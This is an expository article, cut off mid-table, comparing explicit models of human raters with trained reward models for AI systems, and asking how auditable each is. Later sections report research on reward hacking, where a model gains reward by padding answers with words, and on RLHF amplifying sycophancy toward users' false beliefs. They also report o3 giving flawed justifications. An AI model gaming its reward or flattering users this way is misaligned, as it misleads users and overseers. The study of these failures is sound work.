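# Explicit models of the human overseer and black-box reward models: accuracy, data needs and auditability

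## How human feedback becomes a reward

Reward learning is the part of machine learning concerned with working out what an AI system should aim for from what people say and do. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that stands for how good the outcome was, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In a board game, a programmer can define the reward as a point for a win, but most tasks have no such simple measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, though almost anyone can recognise one. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of behaviour in simulated robots and video games, and computed the reward from those comparisons.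 Developers of large language models took up the method, and by 2023 it had become their main way of preparing a model for release, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

An overseer is a person whose feedback trains or directs an AI system. Overseers who judge outputs are usually called raters. The system should serve its overseers' values, and inferring those values from feedback requires an assumption about how people with given values behave. One approach is to write this assumption as a formula or program, called an explicit overseer model, and use it to infer the values from the feedback. The other is to train a neural network, called the reward model, to predict the feedback, and use the network's score as the reward.

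### Signals and values

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) worked with six types of feedback: a rating from 1 to 10, a comparison of two behaviours, a demonstration of the right behaviour, a correction of a poor one, a description of which features are good or bad, and a comparison of two such descriptions. Giving instructions in ordinary language and switching a machine off are also forms of feedback.

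Comparisons are the most common form of feedback, mainly because people find them easier and more consistent than scores. But they also discard information. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always recognize that type A actions are worth 1. Type B actions are worth 10, but raters notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise think they are worth nothing. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons between the two, even though B is worth far more.

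More generally, a rating is evidence about a person's values, given at a particular moment with whatever information is on the screen, and sometimes it is poor evidence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, formed a preference on the spot, or interpreted the same word differently. One rater reads "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive. In the paper's analysis of two feedback datasets, removing the raters whose answers were most inconsistent flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The result therefore depended heavily on which raters were included, though the analysis doesn't establish which verdicts were right. The paper also grants that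 people probably do hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better than another.

### The Boltzmann choice rule

Nearly all work in the field, on both approaches, starts from one assumption about people: they choose better options more often, but not always. The Boltzmann choice rule makes this exact. If r(c) is the reward of option c, then

P(person chooses c) = exp(β·r(c)) / [sum of exp(β·r(c′)) over all the options c′]

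Each option gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total weight. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they pick the option with the highest reward nearly every time. At intermediate values, they make more mistakes when the options have similar rewards, which is roughly how people behave.

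One reason to use the Boltzmann choice rule over other formulas with the same shape is that it follows from a simple model of human error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who perceives each option's value with a random error added and picks whichever looks best. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the person's choices follow the rule exactly. Another reason comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which derives the rule as the description that assumes the least about someone whose choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average. The rule is also mathematically convenient, which surely explains some of its popularity, but none of this is evidence that any given rater follows it.

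With two options the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the usual basis for training reward models. It uses the difference in reward between two responses to predict how often raters will prefer one to the other. The Elo system in chess is closely related and uses the difference in two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins.

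Solving the formula for the reward gap turns votes into rewards. If 73% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.0, so β times the reward gap is about 1.0. The gap is about 1.0 if β is 1, but only 0.5 if β is 2. The same votes can therefore give reward gaps that differ by a factor of two, depending on the β we assume for the raters.

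When all raters share the same β, changing its value largely just rescales the rewards, and the ranking of answers stays the same. When β differs between raters, the values assigned to them can change the ranking. Suppose 73% of careful raters, with β = 2, prefer A to B, and 73% of hurried raters, with β = 1, prefer C to B. Then A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's and C's is 1.0 higher, so C ranks first. Assigning both groups the same β makes A and C tie, and swapping the two values puts A first.

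Comparison data can only partly determine β. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate β for each rater, running from 1 for an ideal rater through 0 for someone clicking at random to −1 for someone who systematically favours the worse item. As Shejole and colleagues point out, the probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward gap, so doubling every reward and halving every β gives exactly the same fit. Adding 100 to every reward also leaves the fit unchanged. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited comparisons would leave several answers that fit equally well. If all raters share one underlying reward, comparisons can show that one rater is more reliable than another. They still cannot fix the overall scale, which Shejole and colleagues set by convention.

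### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues proposed extending the Boltzmann choice rule from choices between listed options to feedback that doesn't look like a choice, such as a demonstration or a push on a robot's arm. Their framework, which they named reward-rational choice, treats each piece of feedback as a choice. It requires the set of options the person had, which may be only implicit, and a mapping (the "grounding") from each option to the behaviour it stands for. An option's reward is the reward of that behaviour, and the Boltzmann rule applies as before.

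| Feedback | Options the person had | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | The behaviour itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Instruction | Every instruction that makes sense in the setting | Any behaviour consistent with the words, all equally likely |
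| Praise or punishment | Praise, punish | For praise, what the robot did; for punishment, what the person had expected |
| Switching off | Press the switch, leave it alone | Standing still from then on; carrying on |

An off switch shows how the inference works. A robot is heading for a rug on the way to its goal, and the overseer switches it off. Two candidate rewards were equally probable beforehand: the overseer either wants to protect the rug or cares only about the goal. Carrying on is worth −2 under the first and 1 under the second, and stopping is worth 0 under both. With β = 1, an overseer who wants to protect the rug presses the switch with probability 0.88, and one who cares only about the goal presses it by mistake with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the press under that reward, then rescales the results to add up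 to one. The resulting posterior probability, meaning the probability after the feedback, is 77% for protecting the rug. With β = 3 it is 95%, so β also determines how much a single piece of feedback shifts the probabilities.

The options the person could have chosen matter just as much. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "do not go into the water", but the person could have told it to stand still and didn't. The framework treats that as evidence that they wanted something else. A demonstration can likewise be more informative than a comparison, because the demonstrator chose one behaviour over all the others, while the rater chose between only two. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards when feedback was limited to five items, but comparisons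 ruled out more when feedback was unlimited.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the system's builder has to guess any implicit set of options, because nobody observes it, and that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. They also don't expect every type of feedback to fit the framework. Metz and colleagues used it for comparisons and corrections, but handled ten-point ratings by ordinary regression, training the network to predict the number.

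### Two routes to a reward

The explicit approach starts with a list of candidate rewards, often expressed as weights on a few named features. Jeon and colleagues use three features in their example: keeping off the rug, not getting it dirty, and reaching the goal. The researcher then specifies an overseer model, which gives the probability of any piece of feedback under each candidate. The simplest such model is the Boltzmann choice rule. More elaborate models add what the person believed or how the person plans. Inverse planning, for example, infers goals by asking which of them would have led a planner like this person to act this way. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the candidates, which provides both a best guess and a measure of uncertainty. Calculating the posterior can be computationally demanding. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality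 Level on Learning Rewards*, could calculate it exactly in small grid worlds by considering only 1,000 candidate rewards, but researchers have to approximate it for richer rewards.

The black-box route is the one behind most language models, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out its usual stages. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on good answers that people have written. They then have models produce pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask raters which is better. In one pair from PRISM, a public dataset, the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the rater preferred that answer. To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace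 its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, −log P(preferred over rejected), with P from the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores cost 0.69, a gap of 1 in the right direction costs 0.31, and a gap of 1 in the wrong direction costs 1.31. Nothing in the loss records whether the rater liked the Ramaphosa answer for being correct, for being longer or for its caution. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. (Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model from the comparisons directly.)

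Training a reward model with this loss also relies on a model of the person giving feedback. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that using the loss amounts to assuming a rater who chooses at random in the proportions of the Bradley-Terry model. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that leaving β out of the formula, as most developers do, is the same as setting it to 1 for every rater. Ghafouri and colleagues spell out further assumptions behind the formula: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the truth when raters disagree. An explicit overseer model describes the person in detail, while a trained reward model mostly leaves that description in the loss, where few people read it as a claim about human beings.

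### Three tests of auditability

An audit checks what a system rewards and why. It can be done by someone other than the builder, or by the builder after the system is built. The main question here is whether an audit can examine the assumed link between human feedback and value.

An auditor can read the link between human feedback and the reward if they can find the assumption behind it and restate that assumption as a claim about people, such as "raters are equally reliable on every topic". Being able to inspect a file of network weights is not enough to meet this standard.

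Ghosal and colleagues show how an auditor could test β against evidence, by calibration. They told people which reward to pursue, collected their feedback, and fitted β to it. Knowing the reward removed the problem of scale. This is a direct test, but it depends on people being able to adopt an assigned goal, and the study with real users had only seven participants. Reward models are rarely tested this directly. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually judge a reward model by training a system on it and asking people whether they approve of the output. Because the reward model was also trained on human approval, a blind spot in the raters can go unnoticed at both stages.

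Auditability depends partly on whether the auditor can predict the effect of changing the link. In the 73% example, the auditor can calculate it, because doubling β halves the inferred gap. If the only way to find out what a change does is to retrain the system, the auditor can still make the change but can't predict its effect.

An assumption can be easy to audit and still be inaccurate. The Boltzmann choice rule with β fixed at 1 is very easy to read, test and change, but it may be badly wrong for a tired rater on an unfamiliar topic.

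## Inferring a person's goals by inverting a model of how they plan

The Boltzmann choice rule needs a reward for every option, but that number is hard to get for many actions. A step to the left is good or bad only because of where it leads, perhaps twenty steps later, and a person who walks away from the fridge may be fetching a glass for a cold drink. Inverse planning gets the missing numbers from a planner, a program that takes a goal and a description of the world and scores each action by how efficiently it leads to the goal. The planner does this for every goal the person might have, and the goals for which the observed steps score well become more probable.

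### From expert behaviour to human guesses

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir applied the idea to machine learning in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward from an expert's behaviour. Earlier algorithms returned a single reward, but behaviour rarely contains enough information to identify one. In one of the paper's examples, an expert keeps taking an action that leads at random to one of three states, and a high reward in any of the three would explain this choice. Ramachandran and Amir therefore used a probability distribution over rewards. They made the probability of an action proportional to exp(α·Q), where Q is the total future reward the expert can expect after taking the action and behaving as well as possible from then on. Their α has the same role as β, and they describe it as confidence in the expert's ability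 to choose well.

A reward in this setting is a list of numbers, one for each state of the world. There are too many possible lists to check, so the algorithm samples them. It starts from a random reward, repeatedly proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects each change depending on how well the new reward fits the prior and the behaviour. The rewards it passes through form a sample from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that a system acting on the expert's behalf minimises its expected loss by planning for the average of these rewards, because the value of any fixed way of behaving is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects. They tested the algorithm in simulated worlds of up to 1,000 states, with programs rather than people as the experts, and their estimates came closer to the true reward than those of an earlier algorithm.

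Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed the same kind of calculation as an account of how people understand each other, in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals, and rated at set points how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall in the middle had a gap. When the dot went round the wall despite the gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal just behind the wall, since the gap would have been the shorter way there. Inverting the planner gives the same result, because going round is an efficient route to that goal only when the wall has no gap.

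The best version of the model, which allowed the goal to change along the way, correlated at 0.97 with the participants' average ratings. A crude rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96 because the last move revealed the goal in most trials. The rule failed only where the recent moves were ambiguous but the earlier path pointed to one goal. In those trials, participants and the planning model both rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the rule rated the two about equally. The experiment also measured how well the model matched observers' guesses, not whether it correctly identified what somebody wants.

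A version of the model that assumed one fixed goal did worse, at 0.82. It could not represent a change of goal, so it counted detours as mistakes. Its best-fitting β was 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the version with changing goals, even though the participants and paths were the same. For an auditor, a low β can therefore mean either that the person is careless or that the modeller left out something the person was doing.

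### One update by hand

Suppose a person at a fork wants either A or B, and the prior gives each goal a probability of 0.5. The planner computes the total reward for each direction. For someone who wants A, it is −2 for going left and −4 for going right. For someone who wants B, it is −3 for left and −2 for right. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a person who wants A goes left with probability exp(−2) / [exp(−2) + exp(−4)], or 0.88. For a person who wants B, the probability of going left is 0.27.

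The person goes left. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.44 for A and 0.13 for B, and rescaling the two to add up to one gives 0.77 and 0.23. If we think the person is much less reliable and set β = 0.2, we learn much less from the same step.

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cost of going left | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of going right | 4 | 2 |
| Probability of going left, β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
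| Posterior after going left, β = 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Probability of going left, β = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Posterior after going left, β = 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The posterior then becomes the prior for the next step. A second step with the same costs would raise the probability of A to 0.91 with β = 1, but only to 0.64 with β = 0.2. The result also depends on the starting prior. If A had begun at 0.20 instead of 0.50, the first step would have raised it to 0.45 with β = 1, and B would still be more likely.

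Suppose an assistant can either clear the path to A, which leaves the person a cost of 1 if they want A and 5 if they want B, or open a door, which leaves a cost of 2 under either goal. If the probability that they want A is 0.77, clearing the path has an expected cost of about 1.9, slightly better than opening the door. If the probability is 0.57, the expected cost rises to about 2.7 and opening the door is clearly better. The assistant saw the same step to the left in both cases, and its choice changed only because of the assumption about how reliably this person acts. An auditor can find that assumption, change it and rerun the calculation.

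### CLIPS: learning from actions and instructions together

People who want help usually ask for it, but often vaguely, as when someone says "Can you pass me the red key?" in a room with three red keys. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that combines such instructions with the person's movements. The main test was a grid puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which the person wants one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors. A key opens doors of its own colour, and the assistant can fetch keys or unlock doors.

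CLIPS assumes that the person plans for both parties, which avoids an endless regress in which the assistant models the person modelling the assistant. For each gem, a planner searches for efficient joint plans, in which the person does some of the work and the assistant does the rest. The Boltzmann rule then gives each pair of moves a probability, which is higher for moves that lead to more efficient plans. CLIPS also starts with a distribution over values of β, rather than a fixed value, and can update it along with its estimate of the goal.

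CLIPS interprets the person's instruction using a small model of speech. In this model, the person looks a few steps ahead in the joint plan, picks out the notable actions, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door, and mentions a random few of them. The result is a formal command, roughly "hand over key 1, where key 1 is blue". A language model, prompted with a few examples of commands and matching English sentences, then gives the probability that someone with this command in mind would have used the person's exact words. CLIPS adds up that probability over all the commands a plan could have produced. The language model is used only to score sentences against commands, not to infer the goal, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used older base models for this because those spread their probabilities more evenly.

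In one test problem, the person asks for a single red key, but reaching the red gem requires two. CLIPS fetches both, whereas a program that took the request literally would fetch only one.

A joint plan predicts the assistant's moves as well as the person's, but the assistant's moves should not count as evidence about the person's goal. If they did, an assistant that had stood still so far would assign higher probability to plans in which it does nothing, and would infer that the person wants something they can get without help. CLIPS avoids this error with the do-operator, a notation from causal inference for a variable that somebody has set from outside. The update includes the probability of the person's moves and leaves out the probability of the assistant's.

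For each action the assistant could take, CLIPS uses the planner to work out how much effort reaching each gem would then require. It weights these amounts by the posterior and picks the action with the lowest total. When a person asked for a red door to be unlocked and there were two, CLIPS chose the door that led to both of the likely gems. The calculation assumes the assistant's uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so asking a question never looks worthwhile. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose planning further ahead to fix this.

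They wrote 30 problems for the grid puzzle and 25 for VirtualHome, a simulated household with tasks such as laying a table. They also recruited 100 people in the United States for the puzzle. Each participant saw 15 of the problems, chose the gems they thought the person in the puzzle might want, and said how the assistant should help.

| Method (grid puzzle) | Probability given to the true gem | Correlation with people's goal judgements |
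|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | |
| Inverse planning from the instruction alone | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Inverse planning from actions alone | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 |

With four gems, a random guess would score 0.25, and no method could score 1 because some of the problems were deliberately ambiguous. The movements alone were therefore nearly useless, but adding them to the instruction raised the score from 0.55 to 0.74. A request for a red key narrows the choice to a few plans, and the direction in which the person has been walking helps pick among those. The pattern was the same in VirtualHome, where CLIPS scored 0.63, instructions alone 0.37 and actions alone 0.25. In the puzzle, the assistants that used only one kind of evidence or took requests literally needed 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps to reach the goal.

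Two features of the test favoured CLIPS. The person in the helpfulness trials was a simulation that followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do. CLIPS also received the puzzle as a symbolic description with the rules written out, while GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images, had to read the grid from a picture, with no worked examples. The correlation with human judgements is better evidence, since the 100 participants made their judgements independently of the model.

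### Newer language models on the same puzzles

The GPT-4V result is now out of date. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested later models on an enlarged set of these puzzles and on two older tasks from psychology. In one task, a student walks round a campus looking for a food truck, and some of the trucks are out of sight. In the other, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain and may pick up packages. The comparison system, LIRAS, still does explicit inverse planning, but a language model writes its inputs. The scores are correlations with human judgements.

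| Task | LIRAS | OpenAI o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and gems, person and assistant | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Keys and gems, one player | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Keys and gems, one player, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Food trucks: what the student believes | 0.80 | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| Food trucks: what the student wants | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Astronaut: how costly each terrain is | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.17 |
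| Astronaut: how valuable each package is | 0.87 | 0.33 | −0.20 |

On the two-player puzzle, the closest to the one CLIPS solved, o3 matches explicit inverse planning. It was also about level when a door needed two keys and when keys opened doors of a different colour. It did worse on both food-truck questions and on the value of the astronaut's packages, and among the key puzzles it was clearly worse only when keys were reusable. In one puzzle, a player walks towards a distant blue key. If each key works only once, this suggests the player wants one particular gem, because a player who wanted any of the others would have taken a nearer key. If keys are reusable, the distant key also gives access to a second gem. People and LIRAS then rated the two gems about equally likely, but the language models still mostly favoured the first.

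Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, got much better results from GPT-4o on the same kind of puzzle. Their agent, Tomcat, is a prompted language model with no planner or Bayesian update. In the stronger version, the prompt includes seven worked examples of the reasoning. On 20 scenarios with clear, incomplete or ambiguous instructions, Tomcat performed about as well as 52 human participants when it ran on GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. The two studies used different inputs and scores, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that much of GPT-4o's difficulty came from how the problem was presented to it.

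All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and a current one would probably do even better. In small worlds like this, accuracy is no longer a strong reason to write out the planner, but auditability may be. o3 did not reveal its reasoning, so Ying and colleagues asked it to justify its answers. They found factual mistakes and illogical statements in the justifications, even where the answers resembled people's. An auditor who relied on those justifications would have been checking an argument that did not support the result. An inverse planner computes its answer from written-out costs and probabilities, which an auditor can read directly.

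### Who writes down the goals and the world?

CLIPS runs a planner for every goal on its list after each step. This is easy with four gems, but if the person might want any combination of 20 household chores done, there are more than a million possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that listing them all becomes impractical and suggest sampling the promising ones. The later system AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the goal.

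Someone also has to supply the list of possible goals, and a faster computer would not remove that need. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so if the person at the fork wanted C and C was not on the list, the calculation would still give A a probability of 0.77. Gaps in the description of the world cause similar errors. If it leaves out a locked door, the method will misinterpret the path of everyone who walks around it. For CLIPS, researchers had to write both the list and the description by hand for each setting. Three systems from 2025 use a language model for some of that work, and each makes a different part of the calculation harder to read.

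In LIRAS, a language model reads the instructions given to human participants and writes the rules of the world in a standard planning language, along with the goals, beliefs or costs that the person might have. An ordinary inverse planner then infers which of these best explain the person's actions. Anyone who knows the planning language can read the code and correct a wrong rule, but they can't see why the language model listed these goals and not others. Ying and colleagues also had to resample the code until it ran, and code that runs can still describe the wrong world. Their method needs the permitted actions and the rules in plain words beforehand, and it reads pictures one grid square at a time, so it is still far from working in an ordinary kitchen.

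The explicit update still helps. Ying and colleagues kept the generated world model but replaced the explicit update with probability estimates from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small language model that had written the world model. The correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on the two-player puzzle, and from 0.74 to −0.11 on a variant where keys open doors of a different colour.

#### Hypotheses from a language model

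Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, also do without the planner. In their system, LAIP, a language model generates hypotheses in plain English about what the person prefers. For each hypothesis, it then simulates the person's situation and estimates how likely they would be to take each available action. Only the last step, applying Bayes' rule, is done with ordinary arithmetic.

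One test follows a person choosing lunch. The person starts where only a Chinese restaurant is visible, walks on until the Japanese restaurant comes into view, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The person probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. This was one of 20 hypotheses, so an even spread would give it 5%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly for the probabilities, while LAIP, using the same GPT-4o for its hypotheses and estimates, gave it 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, LAIP correctly gave the hypothesis only 0.3%. Across ten such walks, LAIP's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of a hand-built Bayesian model.

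Much of the gain came from splitting up the problem. Gelpí and colleagues found that letting the language model do the final arithmetic made no difference with GPT-4o but made some smaller models perform considerably worse. On MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people looking for things in a flat, LAIP with GPT-4 answered 67.5% of the questions about goals correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for humans. On the questions where the person held a false belief, it scored only 46.6%, while an earlier system with a symbolic planner scored 68.0%.

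An auditor can read LAIP's hypotheses, which are English sentences, and its table of action probabilities, and so can trace a strange conclusion to a particular entry. But the auditor can't trace how that entry was produced. In CLIPS, a probability of 0.88 follows from two costs and a β, and changing β changes every entry in a predictable way. In LAIP, the language model produces the 0.88 directly and no stated rule connects it to the other entries, so the explicit overseer model becomes a list of separate judgments about a person. In the open-ended version, where the person can take any action, a text-similarity score also decides which imagined action the real one most resembles, which adds another unexplained number. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the language model may propose biased or stereotyped hypotheses. An auditor who looked could see these, but not a hypothesis that the model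 failed to propose.

#### Goals as programs

A list of sentences still can't express "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order" precisely enough for a robot to do it in a different kitchen. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents a goal as a short Python program that takes the objects in a scene and returns what should happen to them, in what order and under what constraints. A model trained on images and text proposes candidate programs from one to three demonstrations, a planner scores them, and the model uses the scores to revise them.

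The scoring first checks whether the demonstration satisfies the program. It then compares what the person did with other ways of achieving the same thing, because a detour is evidence of an extra aim only if a more direct route was available. Finally, it gives higher scores to more specific programs. Suppose someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. Both "put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright" fit the demonstration. If only one in fifty of the easy ways of moving the mug would happen to keep it upright, the demonstration is about fifty times as probable under the second program, and the robot should conclude that the person cares about spills.

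This model of the person has two rationality parameters, one for how reliably people choose a good strategy and one for how efficiently they carry it out. This is more believable than a single β, since many people choose a sound plan but carry it out clumsily, and an auditor can still read and dispute it.

In simulated tasks about moving objects to the right places, the inferred programs led to success in 59% of new scenes after three demonstrations, compared with 22% without the planner's scores. Success rates were lower on tasks that also involved conditions or counting, at 24% with the scores and 14% without them. On a real robot arm, Zandonati and colleagues recovered the intended program for three of four long tasks with the scores and for none without them. Four tasks are too few to say much about how often this would work elsewhere.

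The finished program is probably the most readable statement of a goal that any of these systems produces. Someone who never saw the demonstration could notice that it sorts by height when the person meant weight, and fix the line. But the program may call the image model, for instance to decide which objects count as fluffy, which puts the definition of the goal back inside a neural network. The prior over goals is also inside a neural network. Zandonati and colleagues note that they cannot update it with data because it belongs to an external model, whereas in the two-goal example it was a pair of numbers that anyone could change. They also keep only the best-scoring program, so the robot acts with the same confidence whether the runner-up scored far worse or nearly as well.

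## What a trained reward model assumes about its raters

Inverse planning requires someone to specify the possible goals, the rules of the world and how people plan. Reward models are appealing mostly because they need only a large set of comparisons, and nobody has to say what makes an answer good. Developers still make assumptions about people through the training loss and what they leave out of the network's input.

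### From a language model to a single score

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of the new last layer that turns a language model into a reward model. The rest of the network converts a prompt and its complete answer into a long list of numbers. The new layer has one weight for each number, and the reward is the weighted sum.

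In each comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, with a strength of one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice. The strength is 0.27 if the chosen answer already scores 1 point higher than the other, and 0.73 if it scores 1 point lower. A surprising vote therefore changes the network more than an expected one, whether the network was wrong or the rater clicked the wrong button.

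The network receives the prompt and the answer, but not the rater's identity, how long they took or what they knew about the subject. The network can therefore fit a pattern in the votes only by treating it as a property of the text.

### What the loss takes for granted

| In the training setup | As a claim about raters |
|---|---|
| One score for each answer | All raters want the same things |
| No β in the loss | All raters are equally reliable on every topic |
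| Each comparison counts separately | One rater's mistake says nothing about the next rater's |
| Each vote counts as a verdict on the whole answer | Raters saw everything that matters |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar assumptions alongside the loss function and adds that real preferences often violate them.

Raters don't all want the same things. Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates from three well-known projects, either between pairs of raters or between raters and researchers, and the rates ran from 63% to 77%. The loss treats this disagreement as noise around one shared reward, so the reward model learns the majority's preference. Sometimes no reward can fit the raters' combined preferences. If three raters rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability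 Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle with these same proportions. A reward that fit the cycle would have to fall by 0.69 from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, which is impossible. The best available reward gives all three answers the same score, even though each rater had a clear ranking. A larger network doesn't solve this, and Dong and colleagues show that it can make it worse, because a network that distinguishes more answers has more such cycles to fit.

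The missing β also causes a less noticeable error. Suppose a good answer is better than a poor one by 2, both for recipes and for legal questions, but raters judge recipes with β = 1 and legal answers with β = 0.5. The good recipe wins 88% of its comparisons and the good legal answer 73%. A reward model that assumes β = 1 everywhere will infer a gap of 2 for recipes and only 1 for law, so the language model will receive half as much reward for the same improvement in its legal answers. Several methods estimate a separate reliability for each rater, but many of them rank a fixed list of items, as *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out, and don't produce a network that can score new answers. A separate β for each rater also wouldn't correct this error if the same people rated both topics.

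Collecting more votes averages out the mistakes that raters make independently, but not the ones they share. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters who have to pick text that satisfies a set of constraints may all drift towards evasive answers. Raters can also all miss the same flaw because the screen doesn't show it.

### How a shared bias becomes part of the reward

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5, but B is 200 words longer, and every extra 100 words makes an answer seem 0.4 better to the raters. B gains 0.8 from its length, so it seems better than A by 0.3. With β = 1, the raters prefer A in 1 / (1 + exp(0.3)), or 43%, of the comparisons.

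The reward model learns only from the votes, and a 43% win rate for A puts its fitted reward 0.3 below B's. With 100 votes, A would still come out ahead by luck about one time in twenty, but with 10,000 it almost never would. More data therefore makes the reward model more likely to score B above A.

If the same bias runs through all the comparisons, not just this pair, the network learns to add 0.4 to the reward for every 100 words, whatever the words are about. A language model in training can then raise its reward by 0.5 by improving its answer as much as A improves on B or, more easily, by padding it with 125 words.

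*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a network flexible enough to fit them, and votes that follow the Bradley-Terry form. Under these assumptions, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the raters' votes do, with both averages taken over log-odds. Strong preferences therefore count for more than mild ones. If agreement wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, the reward slightly favours correction on average.

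To measure how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on prompts where corrections scored higher. This is good evidence about which replies the reward models score highly, but it doesn't show that the raters were the cause, since a reward model might also fail to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

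Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, examined how answer length relates to raters' votes in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 31,000 judgements by 227 identified raters. Answers with at least one and a half times as many words as their rival won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). The researchers then trained two language models on these votes with direct preference optimization, which uses the same loss. The smaller model's answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the larger one's from 310 to 378.

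Length is only one influence on a reward model's scores. *PIKA* (2025) includes a check on 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The reward model gave the highest score to the longest candidate 31% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Some of the longer answers in MultiPref were surely also better.

### Quality and bias fit the same votes

How much of that 73% is bias? The votes can't tell us. In the example, A wins 43% of the time under each of these accounts of the raters:

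| | Raters overrate length | Raters judge length correctly | Raters overrate length even more |
|---|---|---|---|
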